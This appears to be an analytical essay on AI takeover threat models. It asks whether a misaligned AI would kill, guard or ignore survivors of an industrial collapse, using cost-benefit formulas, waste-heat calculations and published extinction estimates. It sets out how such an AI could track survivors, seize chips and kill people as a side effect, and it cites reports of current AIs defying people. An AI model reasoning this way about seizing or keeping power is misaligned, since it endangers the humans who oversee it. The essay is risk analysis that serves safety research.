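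Estimates of how long recovery would take vary widely. Rodriguez's best guess in the interview was a couple of thousand years at the longest. One unfinished draft on the subject starts from the roughly 10,000 years between the first farms and the first factories. If that is the average wait and the timing is random, there is a 90 per cent chance that industry appears between 500 and 30,000 years after farming. If Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did, the average might be closer to 90,000 years. The draft then divides these averages by between 3 and 90 to allow for leftover materials, books and institutions. This gives 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years with the longer average.

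Those ranges are too narrow because they include the uncertainty about the speed-up but not about the wait itself. With both, the first range would run from less than a decade to about 10,000 years. Much of the speed-up comes from a guess that surviving institutions and values would make recovery five to ten times faster. Without that guess, the speed-up is at most ninefold, and recovery could be slower than the first time. The writer has since become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

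Other people think these figures are much too long. One estimated about 200 years, with a century to reach something like ancient Athens and another to build the machines described in surviving books, which took so long the first time because people had to invent them. Another thought survivors would have much of twentieth-century technology within ten years, which seems plausible for using old machines but very unlikely for making new ones. A century or two is believable if several million people survived with their libraries and some government intact. But 800,000 people scattered across the world would need longer than that just to become numerous enough.

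### Recovery with an opponent

Almost none of this literature considers an enemy trying to stop the survivors from recovering. The dangers it covers are cold, hunger, disease and other survivors, and none of these gets worse because a village starts to rebuild industry, for example by building a furnace. Survivors would probably have plenty of time before a natural disaster wiped them out. One estimate, based on how long the human genus has existed, puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than 4 per cent over 33,000 years. A commenter on Rodriguez's study did consider an active enemy, and expected the risk of extinction from war to be concentrated in future conflicts where, among other things, billions of robotic drones hunted down survivors, even in bunkers.

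If an AI were still present, scattered groups would be less safe, because it could go from one valley to the next. The survivors' best methods of recovery would also expose them to it. Rivers, roads and ruined cities are good places to meet other people, so they are also good places for an AI to look. Hilltop fires and radio signals would attract it too. People who stayed hidden in small bands would be safer from the AI but more likely to die out, and they could not rebuild industry, which needs towns and mines and produces smoke.

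How much a slow recovery matters depends on what happens to the AI in the meantime. If its economy doubles every year, as in *AI 2027*, the survivors will never catch up. But if it can't make new chips, and chips last six years on average, only about one of the 15 million in use in early 2026 would still work after a century. By then the AI would have failed, so however long recovery took, it couldn't stop the survivors from rebuilding and they couldn't threaten it.

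A long recovery could threaten only an AI between these extremes, one that keeps itself running for centuries but hardly grows. It might have a dam, a few mines and a factory that makes crude chips. Survivors who grew by 1 or 2 per cent a year could eventually overtake it. But the AI would have generations of warning, and it could destroy their first blast furnace long before they built a tank. Whether it did so would depend partly on the resources it needed to monitor them.

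The AI could also wait to deal with survivors. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that an AI securely in control would have billions of years to carry out its plans. To an AI that expects to last that long, a human recovery in two thousand years is worth preventing but not urgent. So slow recovery gives the AI a good reason to put off dealing with survivors, but a weaker reason to ignore them forever.

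Slow recovery would protect an AI least in the first twenty years or so. To start a rival AI, survivors would need a stored open-weight model, working chips and electricity, which would be easiest to find soon after the collapse, while people who knew how to use them were still alive. As the chips failed and the engineers died, starting a rival AI would become nearly as slow as rebuilding industry. An AI that relied on slow recovery for its safety would therefore have to watch survivors most closely at the beginning, even though they would have rebuilt the least by then.

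## Would an AI do better to kill the survivors or to guard against them?

An AI that had to watch survivors for twenty years might find it easier to kill them. Nate Soares makes a similar argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could threaten the first even if people alone could not. If the first AI let people live, it would have to protect everything it owned against whatever they built next, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier.

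In a footnote, Soares considers whether the AI could monitor people instead. He thinks this would also be harder than killing them, because the AI would have to spot and stop every attempt to build a competitor while clever people tried to fool it. In a second footnote, he adds that the AI might act before it had any better use for our atoms, just to prevent other AIs. MIRI's *The Problem* makes a slightly weaker version of the claim, that a superintelligence with an easy way to get rid of all its rivals for good will probably take it.

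If Soares is right, the premise that killing the survivors would gain the AI little is false. They might own nothing the AI wants, but killing them would still remove the risk that they start a rival AI. However, he was writing about a humanity with AI companies, data centres and chip factories. Survivors of an industrial collapse would have none of these in working order, so his objection depends on whether they could start a rival AI with what was left.

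### Starting a rival AI in the ruins

Survivors almost certainly couldn't train a new model as good as the best existing ones. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, and that assumes somebody is still making the chips. Survivors would instead have to restart a stored model, which would take skilled people, time, chips and power.

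AI chips might be easier to find than expected, because companies have made so many. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. If people kept one in a thousand, they would have 800 chips, equivalent to 2,000 H100s. At nearly 700 watts per H100 equivalent, they would need about 1.4 megawatts, which a small hydroelectric station could supply.

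Stored models would be easier still to find, since anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the best models of any kind. So a gaming computer might hold an AI about as good as the world's best had been a year earlier. Larger open models, which need servers, would presumably be closer to the best.

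Survivors would benefit from falling AI costs, but only from reductions made before the collapse. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of AI ability was falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a rate of 5 to 10-fold a year and cites other estimates that range from about 3-fold on one set of maths problems to 1,000-fold. If the hardware an AI needs shrinks as fast as its cost, an AI that needed 1,000 chips when it first appeared would fit on one chip after about three years at the 13-fold rate, or a little over four years at the 5-fold rate. The later the collapse came, the more capable an AI people could run on a salvaged machine.

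After the collapse, nobody would publish more efficient models or make better chips for the survivors. They would be stuck with the software they already had, while the AI in charge could keep improving its own. Their hardware would also wear out. If chips last six years on average, 800 chips in constant use become about 150 after ten years and fewer than 30 after twenty. The survivors could keep some chips in dry storage for later, but a rival AI running on a few chips at a time would be weak.

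Skilled people would be scarce too. Hobbyists can run a small model on a home computer, so quite a few survivors could probably do it. Wiring up hundreds of server chips, cooling them and supplying them with steady power is much harder. If one person in 10,000 could do this, 800,000 survivors would include about 80 such people, spread across the world. Some of them would have to find one another, the chips and a working power station before the hardware failed.

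### Would a restarted model be dangerous?

A model that survivors restarted would probably be less capable than the AI that had taken over, because companies don't usually publish the parameters of their strongest models. It might still grow very quickly, because copying itself takes only minutes. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, roughly estimates that 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at once in August 2025.

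Fast copying helps an AI only if it has hardware to run the copies. A rival with the equivalent of 2,000 H100s would have about 1/7,500 of the 15 million that existed in early 2026. If the AI in charge had kept most of those, the rival could catch up only by capturing some of them or by building an industry faster than the AI in charge could. Neither seems likely against an opponent that is more capable and has thousands of times as much hardware. Both would be more plausible if the collapse had destroyed most of that opponent's data centres, because the two sides might then be nearly equal.

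A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* raised a similar doubt. A superintelligence would be much better than people at building further superintelligences, so the commenter expected it to worry mainly about whether its own successors would share its goals. Human-built AIs would matter only if AI abilities levelled off somewhat above the human level, allowing a latecomer to catch up. Someone replied that an AI can have more than one problem at a time. That is true, but the problem of human-built AIs might be very small. The commenter concluded that Soares's objection applies during the transition to superintelligence, before any AI is dominant. The survivors' hardware would decay over time, which also suggests that any threat from them would be limited to that period.

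A rival AI might not side with the survivors either. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, Kraus (2025) notes that there could be billions of capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence appeared, and that they might not want any single one to take over. Soares and Yudkowsky answer that people wouldn't know how to steer those agents, which could make deals among themselves and leave humans out. Kraus thinks the agents might be easier to steer than Soares and Yudkowsky claim, and that steering needn't work perfectly to prevent widespread collusion.

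If Soares and Yudkowsky are right about collusion, the rival-AI objection is weaker. A model that survivors restarted might negotiate with the AI in charge instead of fighting it. A rival with a seven-thousandth of the hardware couldn't demand much, so the AI in charge might settle by giving up a tiny share of its resources. The AI in charge would lose everything only if the two could not agree and the rival somehow won. So even if survivors started a rival AI, the expected loss could be far smaller than the phrase "another superintelligence" suggests.

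### How much would guarding cost?

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, replied to Soares in the comments. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious inconvenience from humans much lower than one in a billion by devoting much less than a trillionth of its resources to security against them. He gives no calculation for either figure, so they are best read as a judgement about how large the civilisation's advantage would be.

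Carl Shulman, who has studied the long-term effects of AI for many years, agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment. Replying to its footnote about monitoring, he argued that an AI could give every person several superintelligent guards while using little energy compared with what people's own bodies use. The guards would be more copies of the AI and robots it already used everywhere else. They could also staff a sort of human retirement home and control its technical infrastructure.

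Shulman's comparison depends on future hardware. A human body runs on about 100 watts, while one H100-equivalent chip uses nearly 700. If a stranded AI in 2026 assigned three guards to each of 800,000 survivors and ran each guard on one chip, it would need about 1.7 gigawatts of power and 2.4 million chips, or 16 per cent of all the AI computing power that existed at the start of the year. The guards would also need cameras, vehicles and robots in every inhabited valley, and makers had shipped only tens of thousands of humanoid robots. An AI with a growing industry could easily supply all this, but one that relied on salvaged chips could not, even though it would have more reason to guard against the survivors.

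But it wouldn't have to watch every person. International nuclear inspectors track uranium, plutonium and the plants that handle them, rather than every physicist. An AI could likewise watch for large numbers of chips and the electricity to run them. One commenter on Soares's essay suggested that destroying human technology would be even easier than killing everyone, since eight billion people without technology wouldn't build a rival superintelligence any time soon. The commenter acknowledged that this might be just as bad for most people, who depend on global supply chains to stay alive.

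After an industrial collapse, that job is mostly done. The AI would only have to remove the working chips, and an AI short of hardware would want to collect them anyway. It would probably never find every graphics card in every abandoned house, but a single card can run only a fairly small model, while hundreds of server chips give off heat and need a working power station. Soares was picturing an AI that has to find one secret project among billions of people and their ordinary computers. In a countryside with no grid, a building using a megawatt would be easy to spot.

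Small yearly risks add up. If survivors had a one-in-a-million chance each year of building a dangerous rival without the AI noticing, the total risk would reach about 1 per cent after 10,000 years, which is ten million times Christiano's limit. His figure is therefore believable over the long term only if the yearly risk keeps falling, as it probably would while the survivors' chips failed and the AI spread to more places. It is harder to believe if survivors rebuild their own industry and the AI does nothing about it.

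The survivors might be able to promise peace, so that the AI wouldn't need to guard against them. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a bargaining model of war to conflict between humans and AI. In such models, fighting destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so both would usually prefer some deal to war. They fight anyway if they disagree about who would win, or if they can't trust each other to keep the deal. Goldstein expects both problems to be especially likely between humans and AIs.

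Survivors and a dominant AI would probably agree about who would win a fight, but they would have serious trouble trusting each other to keep a deal. Survivors without chips could easily keep a promise not to build a rival AI. They would be tempted to break it once they had enough chips to build one, which is when the AI would need them to keep it. Monitoring would let the AI enforce the deal without trusting the survivors, but they still couldn't make the AI keep its side.

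### When would an AI spare the survivors?

The earlier inequality compared hunting the survivors with doing nothing about them. Comparing hunting with guarding them requires a slightly different formula, in which some letters have new meanings. Let *g* be the resources needed to guard the survivors, including any land or energy they use, and *k* the resources needed to kill them. The chance that the AI loses power is *p* if it guards them and *q* if it tries to kill them. *L* is the size of that loss, and *v* is the value the AI puts on the survivors being alive.

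Guarding costs the AI *g* + *pL* − *v* overall, and killing costs it *k* + *qL*. It therefore spares the survivors if

*v* > (*g* − *k*) + (*p* − *q*) × *L*

The right-hand side is how much more the AI loses by letting them live. In the table, *L* is everything the AI hopes to have and is set to 1, with the other losses and *v* measured on the same scale. The first row uses Christiano's figures as upper bounds. The numbers in the other two rows are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them.

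| AI | *g* | *k* | *p* | *q* | Spares survivors if *v* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | one trillionth | 0 | one billionth | 0 | about one billionth |
| Weak, killing is easy | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Weak, killing is hard | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

For the strong AI, nearly all of the billionth comes from the risk, which is a thousand times larger than the cost of the guards, so it should spend more on guards. If each doubling of that spending halves the risk, the AI would do best to spend about 30 times Christiano's limit, and the value it would have to put on the survivors would fall to about a sixteenth of a billionth. The true threshold might be lower still, because Christiano was describing serious inconvenience, which is much less than losing everything.

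These are very small amounts of concern. Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, so a billionth is about $100,000. Governments and charities spend far more than that on protecting chimpanzees. The weak AI in the second row would have to care about 60 million times as much as the strong one. Six per cent of humanity's resources is about $6 trillion a year, roughly twice what the world spends on its armed forces. Few people care that much about any group of strangers, especially one that might be planning to overthrow them.

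But if an AI puts no value on the survivors, and killing them takes no resources and is certain to work, the right-hand side is *g* + *pL*. This is always above zero, so the AI kills them however little guarding them would take. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example that you could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you don't, because you have no reason to. Eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts to stay alive, which is very little for an AI that can harvest a star's energy. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that the AI still wouldn't give up that power unless it cared more about people than about anything else it could do with it.

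So an AI would not spare survivors just because guarding them takes few resources. Christiano's and Shulman's replies address the claim that survivors are too dangerous to keep alive. They greatly reduce how much an AI would have to care about survivors to spare them, but don't show that it would care at all. Christiano largely agrees, saying that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh such a small use of resources, and he calls this the real crux of the dispute. Whether an AI would have such a preference, and where it might come from, are questions about its values that we can't settle by estimating the resources needed for guards.

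To kill everyone, a strong AI would have to search caves, islands and submarines for the last survivors. A completely indifferent AI might find that this took slightly more resources than leaving a few cameras running. But it could stop searching once everyone was dead, whereas it would have to keep guarding for as long as people survived. If it expected to last for billions of years, killing them would probably take fewer resources in the end.

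A weak AI might do better to guard against the survivors than to kill them. In the table's third row, hunting them takes more resources than guarding against them, and it is nearly as risky because the AI might miss some of them and turn quiet farmers into enemies. The threshold is then below zero, so the AI leaves them alone even if it doesn't care about them. This is the old argument that killing nearly everybody is difficult, and that difficulty does protect people from an AI that can't search very well.

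The most dangerous AI would therefore be one that can kill survivors easily but can't easily make itself safe from them. For example, an AI might have plenty of armed drones left over from the takeover but only three or four data centres, which would make it strong in the sense that matters to *k* but weak in the sense that matters to *p*. This combination seems plausible, since weapons are usually easier to build than an industry that can replace what they destroy.

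Timing could help the survivors if the AI expects to become stronger. An AI that guards them can still kill them later, but killing them is irreversible, so it has a good reason to wait if it isn't sure whether it will need human workers again. If it gets through the dangerous first years, *g* and *p* both fall. A modest concern for people that would not have saved the survivors in the first year might then be enough in the twentieth, but they would have to live through the first year to benefit.

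All of this assumes that the AI weighs drawbacks and risks sensibly. Levin thinks a significant share of rogue AIs wouldn't. When current AIs defy people, he argues, they have usually slipped into a deluded or openly malicious character, and a more powerful AI might do something similar and kill everyone even though this would badly harm it. That is reasonable evidence about the AIs of the mid-2020s, but weaker evidence about one that has kept power stations and factories running through a collapse, because that takes years of fairly sound planning. Still, a dictator can run a country competently and be irrational about one group of people, and an AI could have the same fault.

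### Weak AIs and AIs at war

Christiano, like Greenblatt, expects weaker AIs to kill more people. He thinks killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, whereas it would make little difference to a very powerful AI. A weak AI might also carry out threats to make people back down, or be unable to make sure they were harmless without killing them. The second row of the table covers that last problem, where guarding takes a lot of resources and doesn't work very well.

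Greenblatt writes in notes for Redwood Research that an extremely small concern for people could be enough to stop an AI from killing them as a by-product of its industry, but probably not if killing them helped it take or keep power. The formula helps explain why, since a strong AI that spares harmless people gives up a billionth or less of what it hopes to have, while a weak AI that spares dangerous people could lose several per cent. But Greenblatt adds that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a while. In the formula, losing those allies would be part of *k*.

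The AI's enemies may include other AIs. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is conflict between powerful AIs, which might have to grow fast or seize resources from people to win. A single AI loses almost nothing in the long run if it delays its expansion by a few days, but when two AIs are competing, a delay by one can leave the other with a much larger share of everything.

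A rough calculation suggests that delay matters much more to an AI with competitors. Suppose that keeping the Earth habitable delays an AI's expansion by a month. By Greenblatt's estimate, an AI with no competitors loses well under a billionth of its eventual resources. But if two equal AIs have economies that double every year, as the robot economy in *AI 2027* does at first, the AI that waits a month will have an economy about 6 per cent smaller than the other's from then on. If the economies double every month, its economy will be half the size, and it might well lose the war.

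The two AIs would both be better off if they agreed to wait, and capable AIs might manage that. Greenblatt is concerned about cases where several AIs are in an industrial race and for some reason can't coordinate. Having many rogue AIs also makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from killing huge numbers of people, even if the rest would not.

Survivors might also matter more in a war between AIs than their own strength would suggest. Each AI could use them as scouts, workers or hostages, and so would have reason to protect the people on its own side and kill those who might help the other. A village that a lone AI would leave alone could be in danger if it lay between two warring ones.

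Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. He added that he hadn't thought about the question much and had meant only to collect the basic arguments. But if one AI wins quickly, it soon has little to fear from anything survivors could build, and Soares's objection about a second superintelligence becomes much weaker. The main danger to survivors would then be that the AI had a use for the land, air and sunlight they depended on.

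## If survivors are no threat, would they be left alive?

An AI with no reason to kill people might still have no reason to avoid killing them, just as drivers kill many insects on a motorway without gaining anything from it. An AI would not need to hunt survivors as a precaution if they could never harm it, but its industry might still use the land, air and sunlight they depend on.

### By-product deaths

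The Hawaii chaff flower died out because people were building near it. Nobody wanted to destroy the plant, and the builders probably never thought about it. One writer on AI risk uses this example to argue that an AI could kill everyone as a side effect of some large project. The writer guesses that more than 99 per cent of the extinctions people cause happen this way, which is much more like the loss of chimpanzee forests than the deliberate killing of wolves.

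The builders may not have known the flower was there. If they had known and liked it even slightly, they could have fenced off a patch. A capable AI would know that people lived in a valley and what a change in the climate would do to them. It would foresee the deaths it caused as a by-product, even if it didn't intend them, so it could prevent them if it cared at all.

*Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* describes several ways an AI's industry could kill people as a side effect. It might heat the Earth, cover it with factories and data centres, or capture all the Sun's energy. The AI might also cool its surroundings to near absolute zero to run its computers more efficiently, or take the planets apart for materials. Remote communities might survive a nuclear war because bombs have a limited range, but an industry can keep growing until it runs short of matter and energy.

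Heat is the easiest of these effects to calculate, because nearly all the energy an industry uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out what happens to an Earth-like planet whose energy use keeps growing exponentially. Let *Q* be the waste heat in watts per square metre of the planet's surface, *S* the strength of the sunlight arriving from space (1,360 watts per square metre for Earth) and *A* the share of it that the planet reflects (about 0.3). If *T* is the surface temperature without the waste heat, the warming is

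Δ*T* = *T* × [(1 + 4*Q* / ((1 − *A*) × *S*))^(1/4) − 1]

Human industry gives off about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts of extra warming from greenhouse gases. Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, the planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. They don't discuss AI, but a robot economy could grow far faster than that. The table applies their formula to three levels of warming they consider, starting from an average of 15 degrees Celsius. The last column shows how many times an AI would have to double its energy use to reach each level if it began with 10 gigawatts, roughly what the world's AI chips needed in early 2026.

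| Warming | Likely effect | Waste heat per square metre | Compared with today | Doublings from 10 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 20 watts | 500 times | 20 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for most mammals, including people | 42 watts | 1,000 times | 21 |
| 42°C | The planet starts to lose its water | 172 watts | 4,300 times | 23 |

If the AI's energy use doubled every year, as the robot economy in *AI 2027* initially does, it would reach the first level in about 20 years and the last only three years later. Survivors would get little warning, because after 17 years the extra heat would have warmed the planet by less than one degree. The oceans take years to warm, which would delay this somewhat. Even if greater efficiency cut the industry's heat to a tenth, it would delay each level by only a little over three years.

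Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because most of the light they absorb would have warmed the planet anyway, but they take up land. Panels of ordinary efficiency on all the world's land would produce very roughly 5,000 terawatts, which is 19 doublings from 10 gigawatts. One doubling earlier, half the land would still be free. People in a remote valley might therefore see no machines until a year or two before they lost their fields.

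An AI could also freeze the Earth by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Some people expect it to spare us because the solar system has so much energy. Yudkowsky disagrees in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, because leaving a gap for the Earth would still mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but won't send unless he wants to. Christiano, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is both more important and more plausible than the loss of the Sun. That seems right, since an AI would probably overheat the Earth long before it could surround a star.

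All these deaths would happen only if the AI succeeded. An AI running on one dam and a warehouse of old chips would not heat the planet, though it might kill survivors to remove a threat. As its industry grew, survivors would threaten it less, but it would have more use for their land. Continued growth could therefore kill them a couple of decades after they had become harmless.

### Greenblatt's estimates

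In rough estimates for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expects about half of the people then alive to die if misaligned AIs take over, and he puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25 per cent. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|---|
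| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| A wish to kill people or do something equivalent | 8% | 4% | No figure |
| The takeover itself | No figure | 5% | 25% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds up. The last row assumes that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, so the exact total would be slightly lower, but the inputs are far too rough for this to matter. To find the expected deaths, he counts everyone in the 25 per cent of cases that end in extinction and about 35 per cent of people in the rest:

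0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

In a later comment, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent, and put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25 per cent. If the 25 per cent covers industrial expansion alone, his total estimate for extinction would now be about a third.

These estimates cover every kind of takeover, including those in which the power stations keep running and almost nobody dies, so they don't imply that survivors of an industrial collapse would have a 75 per cent chance of being left alone. An AI that had caused or allowed a collapse would probably care less about people than the average AI in his estimate. But the survivors would already have lived through the takeover, which is one of the dangers he counts.

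### How little concern would be enough?

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that an AI with effectively all power and no concern for people would kill everyone, unless someone else gave it a reason not to. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect". The two disagree about how likely an AI is to care slightly about people, and whether that would save anyone.

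Greenblatt thinks an AI could leave survivors alive because people are easy to spare. In the comments on his notes for Redwood Research, he suggests that an AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved everyone into them, and then resume. He expects this to delay the expansion by less than a year and probably by less than a month. Leaving the Earth in good condition would cause a longer delay, but probably still less than a year.

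An AI would lose something by waiting, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. An AI that waited a month would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion of what it could eventually have, and one that waited three years would lose less than a billionth. It would lose far less by leaving people their land and sunlight. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on humanity's prospects under AI, puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 4 billion. If each has 100 billion stars, an AI that let people keep the whole Sun would give up one star in 400 billion billion.

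Shelters might work less well for survivors of a collapse than for people in cities, because the AI would have to find the survivors first, and many would run from machines that came to collect them. An AI that cared only slightly about them might not search for long before it went back to building.

A critic warned that AIs might not be even as kind to us as we are to monkeys. In reply, Greenblatt compared the concern AIs would need to have to spare people with the concern people show for monkeys. People spend more than a billionth of their resources on monkeys, even though they mostly ignore monkeys' interests. He thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that AIs that had taken over would care enough about people, in the right way, to avoid human extinction.

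The comparison is much better evidence that the species would survive than that most people would. Another participant cited an AI-generated estimate that monkey numbers had fallen by 90 per cent. If an AI treated people the same way, billions might die and hundreds of millions might live. The comparison gives no reason to think that the people in a particular valley would be among the survivors.

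### Where would the concern come from?

An AI might care about people because developers trained it on human writing, or because their attempts to give it good values partly worked. It might also spare people because someone else would reward it for doing so, such as aliens it might one day meet. Greenblatt also takes seriously the stranger idea of acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do the other a favour because each predicts that the other will do the same. He attributes about 60 per cent of his hope that an AI would spare people to trade of some kind and 40 per cent to the AI's own preferences.

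He gives about an 85 per cent chance that an AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that such a motive fails to protect them. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of roughly 70 per cent that the motive exists and protects them. He raises this a little because some AIs might care about people much more, and others might not want to expand quickly.

The estimate depends almost entirely on Greenblatt's 85 per cent chance that an AI would care at least a little about people. One reader of the notes on Redwood Research's site accepted the structure of the argument but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader allowed about 1 per cent for preferences from training, because developers who managed to instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. Most of the rest came from the possibility that aliens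 would value humans in particular and not accept a trillion other happy beings instead. With the reader's figure in place of Greenblatt's, industrial expansion would kill most people in the great majority of takeovers.

Trade is the more doubtful of the two sources. Nobody knows whether there are aliens to trade with, and another commenter pointed out that some might prefer a frozen copy of humanity, or a zoo designed to their own taste, to living people. An AI unsure who would buy might therefore store people as data, which it could sell to any of them. Training is at least a known possible cause of concern for people, though a small effect could easily disappear as an AI changed itself.

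### Does slight concern win a share of the resources?

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean devoting a small share of your resources to it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, yet always choose a little more of something else over keeping people alive.

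The size of the universe makes this objection stronger. By Ord's figure, an AI that could reach 4 billion galaxies would lose about a fifteenth of a galaxy, or nearly 7 billion stars, by delaying a month. An AI that sets aside a fixed share of its resources for people would spare them if that share were at least one part in 60 billion, which it easily could be. An AI that instead weighs people against other uses of those resources would spare them only if it valued them more than whatever it could do with 7 billion stars, and it easily might not.

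Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of concern that would lead an AI to set aside a small share of its resources for humans. He argued that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources if leaving them alone took so little. The commenter answered that this describes humans well, and also parliaments where many interests bargain, but poorly describes AIs trained by trial and error to score well on tasks. Another critic thought such concern would make a very advanced AI worse at pursuing its goals, so the AI was unlikely to keep it.

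Human behaviour fits Greenblatt's view quite well. Americans have given about 2 per cent of national income to charity for decades, although they have become much richer in that time. But people got their concern for others from living in groups where they needed one another, and an AI's training is quite different. No AI has had a chance to choose between people and a galaxy, so we can't learn much from current systems about which one an AI would pick.

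Yudkowsky also argues that an AI with a budget for many minor causes might still never spend any of it on human survival. If Arnault spent his fortune on random things that cost $77 each, he would run out after a little over two billion of them, and there are far more possible things to buy. This argument is less convincing because it treats humans as a random cause. An AI that people had built, trained on their writing and put to work for them would be much more likely to have some attitude towards humans than towards most things, though that attitude might be dislike.

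Even an AI willing to give up a billionth of what it wanted in order to spare people might not spare them if that meant waiting. If it valued each year 10 per cent less than the year before, a month's delay would lose it just over 0.8 per cent of what it wanted, more than eight million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience would also make an AI less interested in seizing power and more willing to accept a deal. AIs in an industrial race might also want to spare people but be unable to delay without falling behind.

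An AI that barely cares about survivors might still let them die through neglect. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never handle very small priorities well when these are unrelated to their main work, because even an easy task takes some organising. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial project might do better. It would need to, because moving every survivor to safety is a complicated job.

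### What kind of humans would an AI keep?

In a reply on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says it is moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something similar to humans. He expects such an AI to make an improved imitation of us, which he doesn't count as survival. He points out that people who protect nature might well change it deeply, for example to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI that liked humans might similarly redesign them.

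*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, develops this argument using the example of an AI that, among millions of other preferences, wants free people to get what they want. The other preferences would probably distort this one, and the AI would still have to interpret it. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or put digital copies of them into a simulation that one of them eventually rules as a dictator. It might count every animal equally and build a paradise for nematode worms. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these outcomes as illustrations of how much room there is for error, not as predictions.

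The argument is strong against the view that an AI's slight concern for humans would produce a good future. It is weaker against the claim that people would merely survive, because in several of these cases they would, at least for a time. Survival requires only that the AI leave people mostly as they are. How likely that kind of concern is depends on whether the AI cares about the particular people who exist or about humans as a type of thing, like a collector who would swap a damaged stamp for a better one.

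The dispute is partly about what counts as death. The Redwood Research notes count altering people beyond recognition as killing them. They also count uploading someone as killing, which means scanning their brain and running the scan on a computer, unless the person agreed to it or would be content with it after thinking it over. One commenter expected an AI that cared slightly to upload everyone, since people on computers need far fewer resources than people with bodies. Greenblatt replied that whether the AI uploads people or shelters them, its main loss is the delay while it gathers them up. An AI that cared at all about what people wanted would therefore save very little by forcing them to become software.

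An AI might also care about other species. If it valued whales and chimpanzees as much as people, putting eight billion humans into shelters wouldn't be enough, and it would have to preserve whole ecosystems. Doing so would be good for survivors in the wild, but it would delay the AI longer than sheltering humans would, so the AI would have to care more to do it.

### Levin's estimate

In 2026, Levin explained why he expects either few deaths or extinction. He estimates a 29 per cent chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that an AI kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures add up to 100 per cent, so they cover every outcome, including those in which no AI takes over. They can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 25 per cent, which applies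 only if an AI does take over.

Levin also says that, given a takeover, about 89 per cent of people would die in expectation. He doesn't show the calculation, but one can reproduce it by treating the first two outcomes as takeovers and assuming that half of humanity dies in the second:

(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89

On that reading, 78 per cent of takeovers lead to extinction or near-extinction, about three times Greenblatt's figure for extinction alone. But that reading also means that no takeover leaves nearly everyone alive. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed hardly anyone, the expected share of deaths would fall from 89 to 70 per cent. The headline figure therefore depends on how Levin classifies peaceful takeovers, the cases where an AI would be most likely to ignore people.

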